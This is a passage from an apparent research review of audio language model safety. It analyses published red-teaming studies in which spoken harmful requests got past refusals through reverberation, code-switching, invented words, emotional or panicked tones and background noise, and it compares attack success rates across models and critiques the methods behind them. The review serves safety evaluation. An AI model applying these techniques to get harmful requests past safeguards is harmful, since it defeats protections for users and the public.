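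In a 2025 slide presentation, Roh and colleagues answer that an incomprehensible request would lead to an off-topic response, which Llama Guard would mark as safe. One of the paper's examples contradicts this. After a reverberated Italian request for a fake news article that could cause panic, Qwen2-Audio wrote about an update to a card game, and the judge labelled the article unsafe. In the other example, a German recording with added echo, the response labelled unsafe was a general article about the dangers of a global crisis. A human rater might have called both responses harmless.

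Two examples can't establish how often this happened. The hand check of the judge doesn't help much, because it covered only recordings with echo, where most words remained intelligible, and none with reverberation. The slides also cite 67% accuracy on harmless spoken questions as evidence that the models still understood the altered audio, but the paper describes those questions as clean. At least some of the compliance was probably real, since a written safety prompt lowered the success rate under reverberation in three of the four models that could take one. Noise in the judge's labels would not obviously explain that drop.

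Later studies do better by checking whether the model understood the request. Savoldi and colleagues label a response "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses in their tests, but 9.9% of its responses were safe by accident. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) checks comprehension before scoring safety and excludes responses that don't show the model understood the request. Roh and colleagues' reverberated recordings need the same check before anyone relies on the 33.64% figure.

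If the result holds up under such a check, it favours the version of the delivery explanation in which unfamiliar sound, rather than emotion, weakens refusal. The variation explanation fits less well, because one fixed effect produced a rise of 27 points, which is not small, and reverberation was consistently more effective than echo in these results. Hughes and colleagues found no such pattern, although they tested different models. If most of the "unsafe" responses are off-topic, the result supports neither explanation.

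### Languages that few have tested aloud

The spoken tests described so far used European languages, or English in various accents. Text studies found the widest gaps in languages such as Swahili and Hausa, but safety tests for African and Indic speech appear to be missing. Safety tests for South-East Asian speech are only slightly more common. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 speech models and found that only 11 documented any safety evaluation in identified languages, and only three of those included languages other than English. One of the three, SeaLLMs-Audio, covered Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) tests eleven South-East Asian languages on nine tasks, but these measure how well models understand speech rather than safety.

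New text tests are appearing quickly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) translated 400 harmful prompts into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and *AfriGuard* (2026) provides about 500 scenarios for each of nine African language groups. Turning these tests into speech is difficult. A poor synthetic voice would bring back the problem of the foreign-language voices, and human recordings require people willing to say harmful things aloud. In Savoldi and colleagues' study, half of the 52 participants declined to have their recordings released, and 61.5% of those who answered a questionnaire were uncomfortable with releasing their voice saying harmful content. Delivery is also harder to study in Yoruba because it is a tonal language. Pitch helps to distinguish one word from another, so an experimenter can't change it freely and assume that the words stay the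 same.

We can't predict from the text results what such tests would find. Refusals might fail more often, as they do in typed Swahili. Or the models might understand so little spoken Hausa that they comply with almost nothing and appear safe. GPT-realtime-2 already gives accidentally safe responses twice as often in German as in English (16% against 8%), even though developers support German well. If models appear safe only because they misunderstand requests, better speech recognition would remove that protection without adding refusals. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which mixed languages in spoken requests, gives some reason to worry about this, because models with strong multilingual comprehension were among the easiest to jailbreak.

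## Switching languages within a sentence

Bilingual people often switch languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child who described her teacher in German but attached a Turkish possessive ending to the German word for "name". People switch to quote someone, get a listener's attention or soften a remark. Switching isn't a sign of weak language skills. *Codeswitching* (Beatty-Martínez, Navarro-Torres and Dussias, 2020) reviews evidence that fluent bilinguals switch at predictable points and follow the habits of their community. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) reports that switching is more likely in speech and casual writing than in formal text, so developers of voice assistants should expect it often.

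A model may mishandle a harmful request that mixes languages because it doesn't understand the request, or because it understands but fails to refuse. Researchers can distinguish the two by counting deflections, such as irrelevant answers, separately from refusals, and by testing harmless requests that mix languages in the same way. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the deflection label for this purpose after finding that models often gave irrelevant answers to typed requests in African languages.

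### Mixed languages in text

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tried mixing on text models first. They took 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages and had GPT-4o blend the versions, with almost eight languages in the average request. Across the six models in their main comparison, the average success rate was 14% in English, 26% in Javanese and 30% in the mixture. (The abstract reports 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, but the average more than doubled. The 46.7% looks like the success rate of a single model, Qwen 1.5.)

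Most of the rise over English therefore appeared with Javanese alone. Slightly more requests still got through in the mixture than in Javanese, even though about a fifth of the mixture was English. Comprehension was lower in the mixture than in English, with the share of relevant responses, averaged over the same models, falling from 93% to 74%.

People rarely mix eight languages in one sentence, but Yoo and colleagues found that mixing only two also got more requests past the models' safeguards than using one, at least with GPT-4o and Llama 3.

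Mixing languages can also make a model safer. Akinode and colleagues compared harmful requests in African languages with versions that mixed in English. When requests contained some English, Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 15 percentage points less often and complied 8 points less often, so its refusals rose by about 23 points. The average success rate of the harmful requests fell in all six models, though usually by less than 3 points, and it rose for some languages. English seems to have helped the models both understand the requests and refuse them. If so, the effect of mixing depends on which languages are mixed.

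### The same question in speech

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani tested spoken requests that mix two languages. They started with JailbreakBench, an English collection of 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. A translation model put these into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and GPT-4o then mixed the languages in ten pairs, taking 40 to 60% of the words from each language. In pairs that included English, the sentences followed the other language's grammar. A speech synthesiser read everything in a single voice. This gave 1,500 recordings of harmful requests: 500 that each used one language, 400 that mixed English with another language and 600 that mixed two others.

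One person, who grew up with German, English and Italian and has advanced French and Spanish, checked the sentences and recordings for grammar, natural switching and intelligibility. The team regenerated any that failed.

The sentences in *SpeechJBB* are grammatical, but they are more heavily mixed than most bilingual speech. Beatty-Martínez and colleagues cite a collection of Spanish–English conversations recorded in Miami in which 94.2% of utterances were in one language. Speakers in a New Mexico collection placed 93% of their switches at the boundaries between spoken phrases. In the Miami recordings, people also slowed down and hesitated more just before a switch, which synthesised speech would not necessarily reproduce. *SpeechJBB* is therefore better evidence of how models handle difficult mixtures than of how often bilingual users encounter a failure.

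Ceccatelli and colleagues gave the recordings to nine models, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The averages were as follows.

| Request | Refused | Deflected | Complied | Harmless version carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% | 70.9% |
| English and another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% | 67.6% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% | 55.7% |

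Mixing another language with English changed little. Mixing two non-English languages lowered the refusal rate by 11.8 points compared with using one language. Irrelevant answers (deflections) rose by 7.3 points and harmful answers (compliance) by 4.5, so deflections accounted for a little over 60% of the drop in refusals.

The averages cover very different models. The table gives each model's success rate for harmful requests.

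| Model | One language | English and another | Two others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.72% | 2.58% | 7.92% | 4.76% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.60% | 3.75% | 14.17% | 8.20% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.20% | 7.25% | 12.33% | 8.60% |
| GPT-4o | 6.80% | 7.75% | 16.83% | 11.07% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.80% | 10.75% | 15.67% | 12.07% |
| SALMONN | 24.80% | 19.50% | 10.67% | 17.73% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.60% | 24.00% | 27.83% | 25.40% |
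| Gemma 4 | 24.20% | 29.75% | 33.00% | 29.20% |
| Voxtral | 46.80% | 47.75% | 49.83% | 48.27% |

The differences between models are far larger than the effect of mixing languages. Gemini with two non-English languages was much safer than Voxtral with one language. But for eight of the nine models, attacks succeeded more often with two non-English languages than with one language. The success rate more than doubled for Gemini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o. Voxtral's 3-point rise could be due to chance.

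SALMONN is the exception. Its attack success rate fell, but this does not indicate good safety training, because it also refused many harmless requests: 62% in one language and 69% in two non-English ones. Some of these refusals may have been silence, since the judge counted empty responses as refusals and SALMONN gave no answer to 35% of spoken maths questions in a separate test. Without SALMONN, the average attack success rate rises by 6.9 points from one language to two non-English ones, instead of 4.5.

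### Is it the mixing or the missing English?

The one-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest success rate, while the non-English pairs leave it out. Part of the 4.5-point rise would therefore appear even if mixing languages had no effect.

Suppose the English rate were 10%. The other four languages would then have to average

$$\frac{5 \times 16.39 - 10}{4} \approx 18.0\%$$

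to produce the overall figure of 16.39%. Against that baseline, mixing two non-English languages adds 2.9 points. For the pairs that include English, a fair baseline is halfway between 10% and 18%, or 14%, and mixing adds 3.0 points. On this assumption mixing does about the same damage with English as without it, and English only appears to protect the model because it starts from a lower rate. The 10% is invented for the example, but the same calculation with the published rate for each language would be a better test of mixing than the comparison of averages.

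The confidence intervals in *SpeechJBB* are probably too narrow. *SpeechJBB* treats every recording as a separate case, but the recordings are versions of the same 100 requests. A model that tends to comply with a particular request in German may well comply with it in French too.

### Did the models understand?

Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't explain the extra successes. Suppose that a harmful request succeeds only if the model understands it, with probability $u$, and then complies, with probability $c$:

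$$\Pr(\text{success}) = u \times c.$$

Mixing makes requests harder to understand, so $u$ falls. If $c$ stays the same, the success rate must fall as well.

Harmless requests give a rough measure of $u$. The models carried out 70.9% of them in one language and 55.7% in two non-English languages, and their deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. If harmful requests had suffered in proportion, their success rate would have dropped from 16.4% to 12.9%. It rose to 20.9%, so $c$ must have grown by a factor of about

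$$\frac{20.92 / 16.39}{55.7 / 70.9} \approx 1.6.$$

On this reckoning, the models that understood a mixed request were about 60% more likely to comply with it.

Gemini provides the best support for this argument. It carried out 76.6% of harmless requests in one language and 74.4% in two non-English ones, so its understanding hardly changed, yet the share of harmful requests it carried out nearly tripled. GPT-4o's rate for harmless requests fell further, from 87.3% to 79.0%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose by 10 percentage points.

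Results from weak models are harder to interpret. Audio Flamingo 3 tended to describe recordings instead of responding to them, so the researchers had it transcribe each recording and then use the transcript to help it answer, much as a cascade would. Its refusals fell from 66% to 45% with two non-English languages, but deflections replaced most of the lost refusals, and it carried out only 37% of the harmless requests. The rise in attack success for this model, as for Voxtral, could be due to chance.

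Ceccatelli and colleagues also compare models, and point out that Voxtral and Gemma 4 did well on some comprehension tests but were easy to jailbreak. This is weaker evidence because both models also complied with many harmful requests in a single language, which shows that their refusals are poor in general, not that mixing languages weakens them. The comprehension tests also used one language at a time, and different tests ranked the models differently. Gemma 4 scored 95% on transcription but 15% on spoken maths. Gemini did best on all the tests and was also the safest model, so a model can understand several languages well without being easy to jailbreak.

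### Requests that a model half understands

A weak point in the argument is that it treats understanding as all or nothing, when a model may catch the topic of a request but miss the word that makes it harmful. Many of the matched requests differ by little more than such a word. One harmless request asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations, and its harmful counterpart asks for help with a charity fraud. A model that missed part of the harmful request could easily answer the harmless one instead. GPT-4.1 had instructions to count any on-topic response that helped towards the harmful goal as a success, so it might have counted some of these answers, in which case misunderstanding would raise the success rate.

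Speech models get words wrong when a speaker switches languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 recordings of people mixing English and Yoruba. The stronger systems got the first word after a switch wrong 40 to 53% of the time for switches into English and at least 95% of the time for switches into Yoruba. The overall word error rate hid much of this because it mostly reflected accuracy on the English words. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found large drops in accuracy even between English and Mandarin, two well-resourced languages. It tested seven speech models on factual questions asked in English, then in Mandarin with English names and terms. Qwen2.5-Omni, which is also in *SpeechJBB*, dropped from 77% correct to 42%.

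The European languages in *SpeechJBB* are probably easier than Yoruba, but the researchers measured word error rates (2.4 to 7.2%) only for the one-language recordings. They also had the synthesiser read each mixed sentence as if it were all in the dominant language, so Italian words in a German sentence had a German accent. Fluent bilinguals may sound like this, but Roh and colleagues used a similar method to make foreign-language voices read English, and those voices may have garbled some of the words.

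A model might also hear every word and still not recognise the request as harmful. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic content in typed mixtures of English and Indian languages. *Code Mixologist* (2026) suggests that mixed-language attacks succeed because the request contains fewer of the English words that safeguards react to. This would be a failure of safety training, as Ceccatelli and colleagues claim, but the remedy would be to teach models to recognise harmful requests in mixed language rather than to make them refuse more firmly.

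The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. One way to do so would be to have each model translate the mixed recording into English and count only the requests whose harmful part is preserved in the translation. Giving the models the same mixed sentences as text would show how much of the effect comes from speech.

The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. Ceccatelli and colleagues had two people label 180 responses, and the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with them 85% of the time. For German and Italian, the one non-English pair in this check, agreement was only 76.7%, and the two people agreed with each other 84.4% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a response was a deflection or a success. The judge and the human raters almost never confused a refusal with a success, so the 11.8-point fall in refusals is reliable, but it is less certain how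 much of it became deflections and how much became successes.

The 4.5-point rise in success would disappear if about 22% of the judge's "successes" in non-English pairs were really deflections and all its successes in one language were correct. Across all the conditions checked, the human raters classed 19% of the judge's successes as deflections. If the judge made errors at the same rate in every condition, the rise would be almost unchanged, at about 4.4 points. The lower agreement on the non-English pair suggests that the judge may have made more errors there, but 45 responses are too few to measure the difference.

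### Invented words

In a second experiment, Ceccatelli and colleagues added invented words that sounded plausible in the language to the recordings, while keeping all the original words. The average success rate across all the language conditions rose from 18.37% without invented words to 24.6% at the highest of three densities. Refusals fell from 76% to 63%, and deflections rose from 5% to 12%. SALMONN was again the exception, as its success rate fell by half.

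The models seldom gave the invented words a harmful meaning when the researchers asked about them. When there were few invented words, GPT-4o replaced almost all of them with real ones, while Gemini identified about two-thirds as invented. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that the models stop recognising the words that signal danger but still understand enough of the rest to answer. This is plausible, and it resembles the partial understanding that could undermine their argument about mixed languages. But they did not test adding the same number of ordinary, irrelevant words, so the extra successes could also come from longer or stranger sentences.

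The invented words raised success by 7.2 points for requests in one language and by 4.6 points for requests in two non-English languages. The second increase may be smaller because inventing words and mixing languages weaken refusal in the same way, so adding one to the other has less effect. Tone of voice probably caused neither effect, because the same synthetic speaker read every request without instructions to sound upset, urgent or commanding. Mismatched generalisation fits both results better, since the models could often understand the altered requests but had probably seen few like them in safety training.

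## Does tone of voice alone weaken refusals?

Matched-text tests, which change only the delivery of a request, are the most direct way to check whether tone of voice alone weakens refusals. Three teams have run such tests. Two tested Qwen2-Audio with harmful requests in an angry voice, and the model gave harmful answers to 37% of them in one study and about 1% in the other. The third team tested GPT-4o with an authoritative voice and found almost no effect.

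### Three tests with fixed wording

Qian and Li took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another English collection, and used a commercial synthesiser to read each one in six ways. They dropped five requests, three of them because a transcript of the speech didn't match the text closely enough. They gave each remaining recording to Qwen2-Audio once. The neutral voice got harmful answers to 4 of the 95 requests, the same number as typed text. The panicked voice got 38, the angry one 35, fast speech 32, a commanding voice 29 and a whisper 28. The commanding recordings used a man's voice and the others a woman's, so the speaker changed there along with the tone.

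A response counted as harmful only if it had more than 50 tokens of real content and at least two of three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama Guard 3 and a keyword classifier) classified it as harmful. Three people also labelled 200 responses, and the automatic verdicts agreed well with their majority label.

To study speaker emotion, Feng and colleagues built a much larger set of 8,320 recordings. It contains all 520 AdvBench requests, each spoken once in a neutral voice and at three intensities of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Their synthesiser imitated clips of actors. At least three listeners checked each recording, and the team remade it until all the listeners agreed on the emotion and its strength. Qwen2-Audio was one of the safer of the ten models. It gave unsafe responses to 1.54% of the neutral recordings, 1.15% of the angry ones and 2.76% of the sad ones, with the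 other emotions in between.

In their control experiment without persuasive scripts, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 6% of requests whether the voice was authoritative or plain. They report that the rate stayed below 10% for every model, but their table gives figures only for GPT-4o.

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues also compared a neutral voice with an urgent one on plain requests from JailbreakBench. The attack success rate went from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe this as an increase of up to 30% and conclude that delivery alone can work as an attack, though they conclude the opposite from the control. The 30% is a relative increase. If the rates are out of the 300 requests they list for this collection, the urgent voice succeeded on about two more requests with GPT-4o and four more with Gemini. Differences that small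 could be due to chance, so the more cautious conclusion from the control fits both sets of figures better.

The three designs differ in almost every respect except the fixed wording.

| | Qian and Li | Feng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model compared here | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | GPT-4o |
| Requests | 95, from two collections | 520, from AdvBench | Explicit requests, number not given |
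| Speech | Preset styles of a commercial synthesiser | Synthesiser imitating actors | Synthesiser following written directions |
| Typed instruction with the recording | None described | Yes, to respond to the speech | None described |
| Choice of words in the answer | Not stated | Always the likeliest next token | Provider's default |
| Counted as a success | Two of three judges agree, plus a minimum length | GPT-4o finds that the answer follows the request and is harmful | GPT-4o finds a policy violation |
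| Neutral voice | 4.2% | 1.54% | 6% |
| Expressive voices | 29.5% to 40.0% | 1.15% to 2.76% | 6% |

The two sets of figures for Qwen2-Audio conflict. The GPT-4o result is compatible with Qian and Li's finding about Qwen2-Audio, since tone may affect one model and not another.

### The same requests keep succeeding

Qian and Li's abstract highlights a comparison of tone with wording. Adding urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the text and reading it in a flat voice got harmful answers to 11 of the 95 requests. Using "emotional audio" with the original text got harmful answers to 44, and doing both got 48. They conclude that tone matters far more than wording.

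The comparison probably gives emotional audio six attempts and neutral audio one. The figure of 44 for emotional audio is exactly the number of requests that succeeded in at least one of the six versions, and no single voice succeeded more than 38 times. The paper describes the neutral recordings as single-attempt, but doesn't report how many attempts the emotional wording had. Even with one attempt, the panicked voice succeeded 38 times, which is three and a half times the figure for emotional wording. The added phrases were also mild compared with the fictional scripts used in other attacks, so the result doesn't show that tone matters more than wording in general.

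The six-version total is more informative than the ablation. If each version had succeeded independently at its own rate, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - \frac{91}{95}\times\frac{57}{95}\times\frac{60}{95}\times\frac{66}{95}\times\frac{63}{95}\times\frac{67}{95} \approx 88\%,$$

or about 84 of the 95 requests. Only 44 succeeded, or 46%, and the other 51 failed in every voice.

The five versions in the woman's voice must have succeeded on mostly the same requests. Qian and Li report that together they succeeded on 40 requests. The panicked version alone succeeded on 38, so the other four added only two. At least 33 of the 35 requests that succeeded in the angry voice must therefore also have succeeded in the panicked one, as must at least 30 of the 32 for fast speech and 26 of the 28 for the whisper. If the successes had been independent, the overlaps would have been about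 14, 13 and 11. The man's commanding voice added four more requests, twice as many as the woman's other versions had added to the panicked one.

This fits poorly with the variation explanation, according to which different alterations succeed on different requests until an attacker has got most of them through. Most of the effect came with the first expressive recording, as the delivery explanation predicts. Whether a request got through seems to have depended much more on its content than on which expressive voice read it.

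However, the successful voices may have something other than emotion in common. Qian and Li link weaker refusals to high-arousal speech, but the whisper was slower and flatter than the neutral voice, the commanding voice was also slower, and each succeeded about seven times as often as the neutral one. All five voices may have succeeded because they depart from ordinary reading, or because the synthesiser's style presets share some side effect regardless of style.

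Qian and Li also compared their recordings with their own versions of earlier attacks. StyleBreak, which varies speaking style more broadly, succeeded on 27 of the 95 requests in six attempts. A best-of-N attack with 7,000 random alterations succeeded on 41%, hardly more than one panicked recording. Panic may be unusually effective. It is also possible that Qwen2-Audio will comply with roughly 40 to 45 of these requests under many kinds of pressure and refuse the rest almost regardless, which would also explain why the successful requests overlapped between voices.

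### A response to distress?

The results by topic offer some support for the idea that the model treats distress as a crisis and puts helping first. Requests about self-harm succeeded most often, at 10 of 15, and hate speech least often, at 4 of 14. But requests about illegal activities succeeded nearly as often as those about self-harm, at 10 of 17, and panic is no obvious reason to help with them. The counts also combine all six voices, including whispering, so they don't isolate the effect of panic. With about 15 requests per topic, much of the ranking could be due to chance.

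Research on text gives little reason to expect models to refuse less when a user seems upset. *EmoRSS* (2026) compared plain and emotional wordings of the same requests in two text models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Emotional wording made both models more likely to refuse harmless requests and had no consistent effect on refusals of harmful ones. Tone of voice could still have a different effect from wording, but if these models generally refused less when a user seemed upset, the text experiment should have shown it.

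### GPT-4o and other models in Qian and Li's tests

With GPT-4o, 15 of the 95 requests succeeded in at least one of the six voices. Qian and Li compare this with 2.1% for a single neutral recording and treat it as a smaller version of the effect in Qwen2-Audio. However, they don't give separate GPT-4o counts for each voice, and the difference could mean very little because each request had six chances to succeed instead of one. If each of the 15 requests succeeded in only one voice, the average per voice would be 2.5 requests, or 2.6%, which is barely above the neutral rate. If the successes overlapped as much as they did in Qwen2-Audio, the average would be closer to 10%.

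The same problem affects the other two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 21.2% over six attempts, which implies an average of at least 3.5% per attempt, compared with 2.3 to 3.4% for a single attempt with neutral speech or text. SALMONN reached 39.8%, which implies an average of at least 6.6%, compared with 5.1 to 7.2%. Most of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of requests out of 95, so they must come from some other count, which the paper omits. Qian and Li call these comparisons descriptive. Only the Qwen2-Audio counts show a clear effect of tone on a single attempt.

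Two other teams' single-attempt attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that tone has a small effect at most. In Yu and colleagues' test, the rate rose by 1.3 percentage points with an urgent voice. In Feng and colleagues' data, the rate was 3.1% with a neutral voice and between 2.8% and 4.8% with the five emotions. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that no single random alteration worked on more than 4% of requests with either of two Gemini models.

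### Ten models and five emotions

Feng and colleagues conclude that emotion makes the safety of speech models unstable, but the evidence is thin for several of their models. Qwen2-Audio responded unsafely most often to sad voices, in about 43 of 1,560 recordings (2.8%), compared with 8 of 520 (1.5%) for the neutral voice. A difference of that size could easily be chance, and picking out the worst of five emotions makes a chance difference more likely. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave more unsafe responses to the neutral voice than to any emotion.

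The strongest evidence that tone alone can weaken refusals comes from MiniCPM-o-2.6. With anger at high intensity, 16.9% of its responses were unsafe (about 88 of 520 recordings), compared with 3.3% (about 17) for the neutral voice and under 4% for anger at low or medium intensity. Anger also stood out for this model in a simple count of responses without refusal phrases, so the result doesn't depend on the judge.

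This case does not fit well with one of the paper's main claims, that emotions are often most dangerous at medium intensity. Feng and colleagues compared three intensity levels of each model's most dangerous emotion. Medium was worst for five of the ten models: Qwen2-Audio, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Typhoon-audio, SpeechGPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two models were worst at low intensity and two at high, and Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at all three. If all three levels were equally likely to be worst, medium would be worst for at least five of the nine untied models about one time in seven.

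Many of the differences are also tiny. Qwen2-Audio gave about 12, 18 and 13 unsafe responses to low, medium and high sadness, out of 520 each. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave 6, 7 and 3 for fear. Among models with low overall rates, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest rise at medium intensity, with 32 unsafe responses to medium disgust and 17 to low. The data show that stronger emotion isn't always more dangerous, but they don't establish that medium emotion is especially dangerous.

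Feng and colleagues report that most models were less safe with speech than with text. When GPT-4o judged the responses, six of the ten models gave more unsafe responses to speech, and the other four gave fewer.

| Model | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, speech (average of all emotions) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31% | 1.84% | −0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96% | 0.24% | −0.72 |
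| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88% | 0.66% | −2.22 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04% | 15.06% | −3.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12% | 2.61% | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35% | 3.39% | +2.04 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15% | 4.88% | +3.73 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65% | 28.12% | +4.47 |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19% | 68.21% | +23.02 |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46% | 73.55% | +25.09 |

The two large increases occurred in models that already complied with almost half of the typed requests. In the six models that complied with less than 3% of typed requests, speech changed the compliance rate by less than four percentage points in either direction.

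The results look much worse when safety is measured by counting refusal phrases. By that measure, nine of the ten models were less safe with speech, and SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate rose from 20% to 87%. Its unsafe rate rose by only 4.5 points, so most of the lost refusals must have been replaced by something other than harmful answers. Feng and colleagues did not test harmless requests, which would have shown whether the model understood the speech at all.

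### Screams, laughter and white noise

A fourth experiment helps to weigh the conflicting results for Qwen2-Audio. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) converted thousands of harmful requests to speech and altered each recording in 20 ways. Two alterations were emotional, one with laughter and one with screaming, and they also added various kinds of noise. They tried each recording once and counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard 3 judged the response harmful and it was more than 50 words long.

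The table gives success rates for the 2,497 more explicit requests (262 for GPT-4o) and the change in points with three of the alterations.

| Model | Unaltered | Laughter | Screaming | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.4 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | −6.8 | −8.1 | −4.3 |
| SALMONN 7B | 31.4% | +2.8 | +18.0 | +7.0 |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3% | +23.2 | +20.7 | +22.3 |
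| GPT-4o | 0.7% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Emotional voices made Qwen2-Audio slightly safer here and changed GPT-4o's result by one request out of 262. Laughter and screaming made SALMONN 13B much easier to jailbreak, but white noise had the same effect, and machine or crowd noise had a somewhat larger one. Screaming also sharply raised SALMONN 7B's jailbreak rate, but machine noise had a larger effect, raising the rate by 20.3 points.

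Noise carries no emotion, so these results suggest that the SALMONN models react to unfamiliar sound. They also fit Roh and colleagues' reverberation results. Neither set of results comes with word error rates or a comprehension test, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from misrecognised words. The laughing and screaming versions also came from a different synthesiser than the unaltered recordings, so the voice changed along with the emotion.

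To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues mapped the internal activations of three of the models in two dimensions, placing recordings with similar activations close together. In the audio encoders, the recordings grouped by type of alteration. In Qwen2-Audio's language model, they grouped by meaning by the eighth layer, and by the last layer the altered recordings lay close to the unaltered ones, so the model may largely discard how the words were spoken before it answers. In SALMONN 7B, the recordings remained grouped by type of alteration through the last layer. Such maps can hide small but important differences, however, and Qian and Li found that panic moved Qwen2-Audio's activations away from refusal.

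### Why one model gives such different results

Qian and Li's rates for Qwen2-Audio are more than ten times as high as Feng and colleagues' on any comparison of expressive voices, and 32 times as high for anger. Yet both teams found the model fairly safe with a neutral voice, at 4.2% and 1.5%. Anything that made one experiment more lenient overall would have raised its neutral rate as well, so the experiments must differ in something that affects the results for expressive speech but hardly affects those for neutral speech.

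The judges are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. If anything, Qian and Li's rule is stricter, since it requires agreement and a minimum length. Feng and colleagues also counted refusal phrases, and for every emotion, at least 94% of Qwen2-Audio's responses contained one. Some answers apologise and then comply, but GPT-4o found little harmful content in Qwen2-Audio's responses. The model seems to have behaved differently in the two experiments.

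Decoding, the way a model picks each word of its answer, is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies, but Qian and Li's results count against it. Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. If a panicked voice gave every request a 40% chance of success, a model that samples its answers at random would comply with about 40% of them, while a greedy one would comply with almost none, because refusing would still be more likely each time. But in that case, most of Qian and Li's requests should have succeeded in at least one of their six versions, and fewer than half did. The requests that succeeded at all did so in at least 74% of the expressive versions on average. Complying was the more likely outcome for those requests, so greedy decoding should have produced it too.

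Cheng and colleagues found evidence against both causes. They used a judge and a length rule similar to Qian and Li's and left Qwen2-Audio on its default decoding settings, but emotional voices didn't raise the rate.

Qian and Li's higher neutral rate suggests that their requests may have been closer to the borderline, although 4 successes are too few to be sure. In the simple model where influences add to a total, the influence that raised their success rate from 4.2% to 40% would raise Feng and colleagues' rate from 1.5% to about 19%. The observed rate for fear was 1.5%, so a slightly harder set of requests can explain part of the gap but not most of it. Qian and Li's mixture of AdvBench and HarmBench requests could also matter. AdvBench is old and widely used, so developers may have trained their models on very similar requests, and tone may more easily get HarmBench requests past a refusal.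 Qian and Li don't report results for the two collections separately.

Differences in the speech itself are a more likely explanation for the gap. Feng and colleagues' recordings averaged about 100 words a minute, judging by their length and word counts, while Qian and Li used 150 for their neutral voice and a faster rate for the panicked one. Listeners confirmed the emotions in Feng and colleagues' recordings. Qian and Li checked theirs with acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, which don't guarantee that a person would hear panic. Their presets may have sounded more extreme or stranger than the actors. Intensity within the actors' range doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen2-Audio gave only about 18 unsafe responses to the 1,560 angry recordings. Even if all of these came from the 520 most intense recordings, the rate would be 3.5%.

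The other strong candidate explanation is the text prompt that Feng and colleagues sent with each recording, which told the model to respond to the speech. Qian and Li describe an attacker who sends only audio. A typed instruction might make the input more like the text conversations in which the model learned to refuse. The model refuses requests in a neutral voice anyway, so the instruction would make a visible difference only with expressive speech, which is the pattern that needs explaining. *I am bad* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that used specially computed noise, found that accompanying prompts made the attacks less successful. Those attacks did not involve tone, so the finding shows only that such an effect is possible.

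Neither team varied only the synthesiser or only the typed instruction, so both explanations remain guesses. Qian and Li's 40% is a large, unconfirmed result for one model under one set of conditions. The figures from Feng and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues make it hard to treat the 40% as typical even of that model.

### Human voices and replayed recordings

Synthetic emotion may affect a model differently from emotion in a human voice, and few tests have used human speakers. Qian and Li had three English speakers each record the same 20 requests, with coaching for the panicked voice. The panicked voice succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (42%) and a commanding tone in 19 of 60 (32%). These rates are close to those for the synthetic voices, which makes it less likely that an oddity of the synthesiser caused the whole effect. But the paper gives no figure for the same people speaking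 neutrally, so readers cannot tell how much the tone added. The 60 recordings also contain only 20 distinct requests, and a request that succeeds for one speaker will probably succeed for the others.

Qian and Li also played some recordings through a smartphone in a quiet room and re-recorded them from a metre away. The model still gave harmful answers, though less often than when it received the audio directly. Their counts were incomplete, and they give no rate.

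Yu and colleagues recorded human speakers reading persuasive scripts, so their recordings don't isolate tone the way the control does. With the same script, an authoritative reading succeeded on two more of the 20 requests than a plain reading did, for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the teams used speech from people who were actually frightened or angry.

### What others can check

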